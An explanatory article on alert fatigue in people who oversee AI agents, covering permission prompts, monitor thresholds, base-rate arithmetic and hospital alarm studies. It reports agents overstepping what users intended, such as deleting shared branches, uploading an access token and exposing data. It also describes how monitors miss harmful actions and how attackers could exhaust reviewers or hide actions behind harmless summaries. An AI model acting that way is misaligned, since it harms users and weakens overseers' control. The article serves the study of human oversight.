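# Alert fatigue in people who monitor autonomous AI agents

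## How people watch AI agents, and what one alert tells them

An AI agent is a system that carries out an assigned task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can edit files, send messages, move money or delete records. The companies that build and run agents usually have a person, called the operator, who can object to what an agent does. The operator works from alerts, which are messages that flag an action for review before, during or after the agent takes it.

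Nearly all of these alerts concern harmless actions. People who receive many alerts tend to respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all. This weaker response is called alert fatigue, whatever its cause. Hospital staff and computer security analysts had this problem long before AI agents existed. It now also affects software developers and office workers, who use agents to get work done and supervise them on the side.

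People supervise agents because agents do go wrong in ordinary use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, and that two hours passed before anyone caught it.

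### Permission prompts and monitors

Operators monitor agents in two ways. In the older and simpler one, the agent issues a permission prompt, an alert that holds an action until the operator approves or rejects it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode starts with permission only to read. When it needs to edit a file, run a test or execute a command, it prompts the user, who can approve that one action or allow it from then on. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

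Under the other arrangement, an automatic monitor follows the agent's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The monitor may be a set of rules, a small trained classifier or a second language model. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes such systems as flagging anomalies in real time, then either halting the agent or escalating. Escalating means passing an event from an automatic check to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. The agent may keep working while the alert waits, and some operators look at alerts only after the run has finished.

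What an operator can still achieve depends on timing. Rejecting a prompt before the agent acts prevents the harm, though the agent stands idle until somebody answers. An operator who reads an alert an hour later can at best limit the damage. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) add that monitoring an agent live is harder than reviewing its run afterwards. The operator has just as much to read, and has to interpret it while the agent is still changing its plan.

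Products increasingly combine these arrangements. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier for new sessions on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Instead of approving each step, the operator now handles the cases that the automatic check passes on.

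### From an action to a response

In one event from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The monitor first has to detect the command. It then gives the command a risk score, a number for how likely or how serious the harm is. Any suppression rules apply next, withholding alerts that the system would otherwise show, either permanently or temporarily. If the user once clicked to allow every command of this type, the alert may never reach anyone.

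The interface may then group the remaining alerts, showing several as one item that the operator can expand. The deletion might share an item with thirty routine repository commands. The item then enters a queue sorted by age or score. The operator may eventually open it, judge what the command would do, and then approve it, reject it, pause the agent, undo the action, or escalate. If there was no permission prompt, the agent may have deleted the branches while the item was in the queue.

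Real systems put these links in different orders, and the order matters. Claude Code applies its rules before a classifier scores the action. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search. The user's own rules allow more, and auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder. Only the remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests, reach the classifier. A broad rule would therefore let the most dangerous commands skip every later check, so Anthropic switches off blanket permissions, such as a rule allowing any shell command, when a session enters auto mode.

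### Hits, misses and the threshold

A monitor has a hit when it raises an alert on a harmful action and a miss when it fails to alert on one. A false alarm is an alert for a condition that isn't present. A non-actionable alert requires no response, though it may be correct. For example, if an alert correctly reports "The agent deleted 14 branches on the server" and the user wanted them deleted, the operator has nothing to do but has still spent as long reading it as they would a false alarm.

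The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of alerts that are correct. People often confuse the last two, which is a serious mistake because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 2% can have a precision below 1%.

The threshold is the risk score at which the monitor raises an alert. Suppose most harmful actions score above 0.6 and most harmless ones below 0.3, with a mixture of both in between. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. Only a monitor that better separates harmful actions from harmless ones can reduce both misses and false alarms.

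Anthropic's classifier shows a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses on real data, although the company added a second stage rather than just moving one threshold. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to re-examine the actions the first one flagged. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rates are much less reliable than the false-alarm rates, because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, while the false-alarm rates are based on 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees.

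In practice, the number of alerts an operator can review in a day often determines the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that review capacity determines the false-alarm rate a team can handle. If a person can properly read 50 alerts a day, out of 10,000 actions, that rate is about 0.5%. Some monitors cannot reach a rate that low at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless runs, every threshold that flags anything also flags that 3%.

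### Why most alerts are false

Precision, the share of alerts that are true, depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. For example, a company's agents might perform 10,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. If its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it raises an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alerts and 0.02 × 9,998 ≈ 200 false ones a day. Precision is then 1.9 / 201.9, or about 0.94%, so the operator opens roughly 106 alerts for each true one.

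In general, with *b* for the share of actions that are harmful, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the monitor still raises 1.9 true alerts but only about 10 false ones. Precision rises to 16%, so about one alert in six is true. The table compares these two hypothetical monitors with the stages of Anthropic's classifier, again assuming 2 harmful actions in 10,000.

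| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 2% | 1.9 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.94% |
| Example, fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 16% |
| Claude Code, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 1.9 | 850 | 0.13 | 0.22% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 | 0.34 | 4.0% |

Raising the hit rate, *h*, to 100% while *f* stays at 2% would increase precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of all alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 5,300. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Because attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits what the software can do. The fallacy is judging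 an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rarely the event occurs. The effect is strong even when harm is fairly common. In a classroom example from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is 90% accurate, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

By the same arithmetic, published test scores are a poor guide to how many of an operator's alerts will be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does. The first monitor in the table would show a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the cases are harmful.

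A false-alarm rate of 2% is not a safe guess for a language model acting as monitor, either. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), three current models judged whether the user should be told about an agent's decision. Given raw inputs from three test sets, they wrongly said yes in 22% to 88% of the samples that called for no disclosure. A method that ties the monitor's judgement to evidence from the run lowered the rate in eight of nine comparisons, and brought it to between 12% and 16% for one model. Routine work probably contains fewer close calls than these samples did, so the rates should not be used in the table unadjusted, but they are far above 0.1%.

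How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on what it triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of data leaks at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless tool calls. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, reviewers have to check that 5%. If each flag halts the agent, the relevant figure is the share of episodes with at least one flag, which was 59%. It would have been about 69% if the flags had fallen independently, but they clustered in the same episodes. A threshold that produces a manageable review queue may therefore cause too many interruptions when each flag prompts for permission or halts the agent.

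### What the operator has to judge

A bedside heart monitor compares a measured number with a limit, and a nurse can check the alarm against the patient. A pressure alarm in a chemical plant works similarly. An alert about an agent, by contrast, usually points to code or text that the operator has to understand before knowing whether anything is wrong, which can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to identify the two US cities farthest apart from west to east among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

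Even an operator who understands a command may not be able to tell whether it is harmful. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is the team's own and a leak if it is public. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, as when it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree on such a case. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agent handles new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer must decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Whether an alert is a hit or a false alarm is therefore partly a matter of opinion, which is seldom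 true of alarms from a pressure gauge.

Alerts can also multiply faster than on a hospital ward, where the number of beds is fixed, because a developer can start ten more agents in a minute. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 10,000 actions a day produce 200 false alarms, and 100,000 produce 2,000. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls the result oversight saturation. It also describes how agents that delegate to one another spread the reasoning behind a decision across several records, so no single log contains all of it.

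### Why institutions still want a person there

Regulators still ask for human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interrupt them and override their output. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits that users set. An agent's early mistake can compound over later steps, so somebody has to be able to stop it. Human review also matters for accountability because, as Reid and colleagues note, nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. However, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cautions that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve the outcome.

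The industry has largely given up on having this person approve every action. In responses to a US government consultation on the security of agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users get used to confirmation prompts and approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that people should be sent only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this weakness by wearing reviewers down with requests or by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

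One common proposal is graduated autonomy, in which operators relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would reduce the number of prompts, but Passi and Singh argue that an agent that nearly always works can be harder to oversee than one that fails often, because its users grow complacent and get little practice at noticing failures.

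## Why people stop responding to alerts

"Alert fatigue" refers to at least five different processes. An operator may no longer notice a familiar prompt, may have learnt that it is usually wrong, or may have no time to read it. Attention also declines during long periods of monitoring, and people who almost never meet a real problem get worse at spotting one. All five look the same in a log, which shows only that nobody acted on an alert, but they need different remedies. For example, redesigning a prompt won't help an operator who has ten hours of alerts to read in an eight-hour shift.

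| Cause | Why the response weakens | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The alert looks like the ones before it | A change in how the alert looks |
| Discounting | Earlier alerts were mostly false | Higher precision, or a quick way to check |
| Overload | Alerts and other work need more time than the operator has | Fewer alerts or less other work |
| Vigilance decrement | The operator has been watching for a long time | Breaks and shorter watches |
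| Rarity | Real events almost never occur | More frequent events, real or staged |

Researchers have separated these causes mostly in laboratory studies of students. In a workplace, several of them probably affect the same person at once.

### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. The response returns, at least partly, after a break from the stimulus, and when the stimulus changes. General tiredness differs because it would also weaken the response to new stimuli.

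*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, attributes the effect to an unconscious comparison. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. If the next warning matches the model, the brain inhibits the response and they rely on the model instead of looking again. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. They found that activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a security warning and fell further after that.

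Vance and colleagues studied habituation to security warnings over five consecutive weekdays. Fifteen people lay in a scanner each day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 40 warnings a day, four times each. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and the other 20 looked different each time, with changes such as an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also showed ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones a day, so that they could tell habituation from fatigue.

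Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings were repeated within each session. The average number of eye fixations (points where the gaze rests) on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It fell less for warnings that changed their appearance.

Because eye movements don't show what people decide, the same team also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students visited an app store that the researchers had secretly built, then installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on those permissions. They saw fewer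 than five permission screens a day on average. The share of dangerous apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings changed in appearance.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But both groups could have learned that, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that appearance alone makes a difference. Changing the warnings' design every four days slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The experiment doesn't show how well such warnings would work over a year of daily use.

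People are especially likely to habituate to a coding agent's permission prompts, because usually only one line of text changes from one prompt to the next, and any danger is in that line. Vance and colleagues review an earlier online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% of participants noticed the change immediately.

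The remedy is therefore to vary how prompts look. It seems better still to match the look to the content, so that a prompt to delete files never looks like one to read them. But the experiments with changing warnings varied the look at random, so they didn't measure how much more this would help.

### Discounting unreliable alerts

An operator can notice an alert and still give it little weight because earlier ones were false. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and later warned them again. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. Changing an alert's colour should do little here, because the operator doubts that the alert is true.

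In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a strategy called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

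Probability matching sounds like a reasonable compromise, but it produces more errors than an all-or-nothing strategy. Suppose a person cannot check an alarm before responding. If the alarm's precision is *p* and the person answers a share *r* of alarms at random, the expected share of correct decisions is:

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

When alarms have a precision of 25%, a person who matches that rate by responding to 25% of them makes the correct decision 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm is correct 75% of the time. Ignoring every alarm is the best available strategy whenever precision is below 50% and misses and false alarms are equally harmful. The second condition is important because a missed fire does far more harm than a needless evacuation.

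*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of precision in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. Precision, the share of alarms that were true, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, students could not check an alarm before deciding whether to respond. At 10% precision, they answered only about 16% of alarms by the second half. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

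False alarms can also slow people down before they stop responding. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment from *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slowly when 25% were.

In the second chemical plant experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new participants a button for inspecting a flagged container. An inspection took about eight seconds, during which participants couldn't do their other work, yet they rarely ignored alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, they checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98%. In a third experiment with 60 people, lengthening the inspection to about 14 seconds reduced checking only a little.

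Because of all this checking, participants in the groups with a precision of 50% or less completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The authors call this over-checking, because participants tolerated a 10% risk of responding to a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, even though the penalties were equal. The participants may have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse, regardless of the scoring rules.

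So raising precision and giving operators a quick, conclusive way to check alerts both reduce discounting. Such a check is harder to provide for AI agents, because reading a command is seldom as conclusive as the check in the plant simulation. The lowest precision in these experiments was 10%, about ten times that of the example monitor in the previous section. I expect checking to fall off below 10%, but these experiments cannot show where.

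### Overload

Overload occurs when alerts and other duties need more time than the operator has, even if every alert is correct. At three minutes each, the example monitor's 202 alerts a day take about ten hours to read. In an eight-hour shift with no other work, the operator can either read 160 and leave 42 unread or skim them all.

The last experiment by Manzey and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect. Sixty new participants had the same alarms and eight-second check as before, but also had to exchange coolant tanks. At 10% precision, they now ignored most alarms, and three of the twelve in that group ignored more than 90%. At 70% precision, they mostly obeyed the alarm without checking it. Checking was still the most common response only at 30% and 50%. Busy people apparently relied on what they knew about the alarm's general reliability instead of examining each case.

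This evidence is limited because it compares separate experiments with different volunteers, and because the extra load came from another task, not from extra alerts. However, developers who supervise agents while doing other work face a similar kind of load.

If overload is the cause, people should respond normally again as soon as they have time. An operator who has time and still ignores alerts is doing so for another reason. The remedy for overload is to send each person fewer alerts, employ more reviewers or take away other duties. Improving precision also helps if it is done by removing false alarms, since that shortens the queue.

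### The vigilance decrement

People get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in steps, one a second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Over a two-hour watch, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. Rest breaks prevented much of the decline, as did telling the volunteers how they were doing.

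The clock test has no alarm sound or flashing light, so the volunteers had no alert to distrust. Their situation is closest to that of a person who watches an agent's activity live or works through a long queue of mostly harmless items. A developer who gets an occasional prompt while doing something else is in a different situation.

Psychologists still disagree about why people report fewer signals the longer they watch. Some attribute the decline to boredom, saying the task demands so little that attention drifts. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that people find sustained watching demanding and stressful, and that it uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Other researchers attribute part of the decline to caution, because observers who learn that signals are rare start to want more evidence before reporting one.

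If operators stop responding because they are bored, they need more to do, but if monitoring has depleted their mental resources, extra work would make things worse. Breaks make sense under either explanation.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) showed this with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

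After a long run of images without a target, people give up each search sooner and become less willing to report a target. Some misses may also happen because people press the wrong key in haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the increase in misses disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a search of baggage images and still found many misses, so hasty key presses don't seem to be the full explanation.

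The 1% condition is close to that of an operator whose alerts have a precision of 0.94%. Such an operator might open all 202 alerts, trust the monitor completely and still overlook a harmful command. The 30% figure may not carry over, because reading code is a different task from searching an image, but it is a reason not to assume that an operator who opens an alert will notice the harmful command.

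Making alerts more precise should help, because a larger share of the queue would then be real events. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous events and telling operators whether they caught them should also help. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, people were more willing to report rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

### Compliance and reliance

The absence of an alert also gives the operator information. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, therefore distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means staying passive when none does. An operator complies by examining a flagged command and relies on the monitor by leaving unflagged commands alone.

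In theory, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance should depend on negative predictive value, the share of unflagged actions that are harmless. When harm is rare, precision can be far lower than negative predictive value. In the example from the previous section, fewer than one alert in a hundred is true, but only about one unflagged action in 98,000 is harmful, so a rational operator would doubt the monitor's alerts but trust it when it raises none.

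In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The last group's alarm raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

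During silent periods, the group with false alarms had an average tracking error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or none. They apparently kept looking at the gauge, even though silence always meant that it was fine and they could have concentrated on the joystick until the alarm sounded. False alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

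The students with false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than those whose alarm missed failures. Their tracking error was higher too, at 243 against 182, but the difference was not statistically significant with only about eight people in each group. These students responded selectively, to 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, which was possible because they could read the gauge themselves.

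Studies disagree about whether false alarms also make people rely less on an alarm system's silence. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of this, but they had not designed their experiments to test it, and silence was also most trustworthy in their groups with the most false alarms. They list *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, among the studies that do support the effect. If the effect is real, operators lose time both reading false alarms and checking actions that the monitor correctly left alone.

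### How automation bias differs

Automation bias is excessive trust in an automated system, here the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and treats it separately from approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) calls over-reliance a recognised source of bad outcomes in computerised decision support.

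Alert fatigue and automation bias can lead to the same approval for different reasons. Suppose an agent asks to delete shared branches. One operator approves without reading the request because the last fifty prompts were harmless. Another reads the command and has a doubt, but approves anyway, assuming the agent must have checked. Fewer prompts might help the first operator, but the second would need a reason to question the agent, such as evidence of its past mistakes or an independent account of what the command will do.

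An experimenter could separate alert fatigue from automation bias by changing one thing at a time. If operators approve more harmful actions when the number of prompts rises and the agent stays the same, the cause is some form of alert fatigue. If they approve more harmful actions after being told the agent is highly reliable, and the prompts stay the same, the cause is automation bias. In practice the two tend to grow together, because operators trust a more reliable agent more and also see fewer true alerts among the false ones.

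### When checking an alert pays

An operator who ignores alerts when only 0.94% of them are true may be desensitised or may be making a sensible decision. Desensitisation is a fall in an individual operator's response to true alerts, caused by earlier exposure to alerts. Whether ignoring alerts is rational depends on how the harm from missing a true alert compares with the effort of checking them all.

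Let *p* be the precision, *H* the harm that a check would avert if the alert is true, and *c* the cost of checking. Ignoring an alert costs *pH* on average, and checking it costs *c*. Checking therefore pays when:

*pH* > *c*, or equivalently *H* > *c* / *p*

At a precision of 0.94%, checking an alert is worthwhile only if the harm averted would exceed about 106 times the cost of the check. If a check takes $5 worth of an engineer's time, that threshold is about $530. An engineer can then reasonably ignore an alert about a stray temporary file, but not one about shared branches if their deletion would lose a team several days of work. At the 4% precision estimated earlier for both stages of Anthropic's classifier, the harm would need to be only about 25 times the cost.

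An operator can be both desensitised and rational. Someone who checked every alert in the first week, learnt that almost all were false and then stopped checking has become desensitised, but has also made a good decision if the possible harms are small. Someone who knew from the start that almost all alerts were false and never checked them is not desensitised, because exposure didn't change their behaviour. Ignoring minor and catastrophic alerts alike is harder to defend, whatever the operator's past experience, because the decision to check should depend on how much harm a missed alert could cause.

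The rule assumes that a check always works. In reality, the operator may overlook a harmful action or block a harmless one. Let *d* be the chance of recognising a harmful action, *w* the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and *L* the cost of doing so. Checking then pays when:

*pdH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*wL*

Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of rare targets. If operators miss harmful actions at the same rate, checking is worthwhile only when the harm from one such action exceeds about 152 times the cost of a check. The multiple rises to about 300 if operators also block 5% of harmless actions and each wrong block costs 20 times as much as a check.

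Using one average precision for every alert is also a simplification. An alert about a database deletion may be far more likely to be true than one about a web request, and an operator who can see the difference should take it into account. *H* is only the harm that the operator can still prevent, so it shrinks while an alert waits in the queue. When more alerts satisfy the rule than the operator has time to investigate, the operator should start with those whose investigation would prevent the most expected harm per minute.

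The rule also assumes that the person who loses time to an alert is the one harmed by ignoring it. A developer loses the three minutes, but the harm may fall on the employer or on customers whose data leaks. Ignoring the alert can then be rational for the developer even though it is bad for others.

Precision can change in response to what operators do. Ignoring a type of alert may stop being rational once attackers learn that operators do it, because attackers then have a reason to hide harmful actions among those alerts. Operators who never open alerts also cannot discover that the monitor has improved.

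## Evidence from hospitals, air traffic control and security operations

The experiments that separate the causes of alert fatigue mostly used students in short sessions. Field studies follow people who answer alerts at work, where some alerts warn of real danger. The causes are harder to separate in field studies, because the nurse who gets the most alarms may also have the sickest patient and the least free time. Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals.

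### How many alarms intensive-care staff hear

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm over 31 days in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors of 461 patients raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

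Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. They checked each alarm against the patient's heart tracing and, where necessary, blood pressure and oxygen readings. The proportion of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat, so a nurse would have good reason to take some alarms more seriously than others.

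Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but treatment guidelines don't call for drugs if it lasts less than 30 seconds. The monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those for one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or longer, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

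A few patients accounted for much of the alarm load. One produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms because their heart signal was so weak in most of the recording leads that the monitor kept missing heartbeats. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted its settings for the patient's persistently irregular, fast heartbeat.

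In the units Drew and colleagues studied, alarm precision was low enough for staff to start discounting alarms, and the volume was high enough to overload them. But the study didn't measure responses, so we can't tell from it whether staff responded any less.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital, with up to six small cameras in each patient's room. Reviewers watched the recordings and classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. By that standard, 87.1% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable.

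The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door after each of 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared each response time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
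|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

After many non-actionable alarms, intensive care nurses' response times increased across the whole range. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed but the slowest responses became much slower, so a hospital that tracked only the median would have missed this slowdown.

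The pattern fits alert fatigue, but it also fits other explanations. Habituation, discounting and overload would all produce it, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse who has just dealt with 80 alarms from one child may also have good reason to think the child is fine. The highest category contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and its response times did not differ significantly from those in the middle category.

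Nurses outside the room also had little information about each alarm. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse could not tell a dangerous heart rhythm from a low oxygen reading caused by a wriggling child.

The same team later filmed 551 hours of care for 100 children and 38 nurses on one ward, enough to examine several factors at once. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how quickly nurses responded, so the larger study did not confirm the main result of the smaller one.

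According to CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, had less than a year of experience, or had already responded to an alarm from the same child. They were also faster when no family member was at the bedside, and got a little slower with each hour of the shift.

The effect of having only one patient suggests overload. The slowdown over a shift could come from tiredness, a vigilance decrement or the accumulated effect of that day's alarms. New nurses may respond quickly because they haven't yet heard years of false alarms. If so, desensitisation builds up over a career, and a two-hour window would miss it. Or they may respond quickly because they can't yet tell which alarms are safe to ignore.

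In one study, nurses took several minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute when it was actionable. CHOP Research Institute interprets this as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives a similar explanation in its title. If so, the slow average mostly reflects alarms that could wait. But the study included only 50 actionable alarms, so its estimate for them is uncertain, and a single ignored emergency would matter more than the average response time.

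A more recent Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments and found that alarm volume made little difference to how quickly staff confirmed high-severity alarms. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour delayed the confirmation of high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour did the same for low-severity ones. Staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so these times don't measure how carefully anyone looked.

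### Overload or desensitisation in prescribing

Drug alerts resemble an agent's permission prompts more than bedside alarms do, because they appear as text on a screen and interrupt someone during another task. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used drug alerts to test two competing explanations of alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

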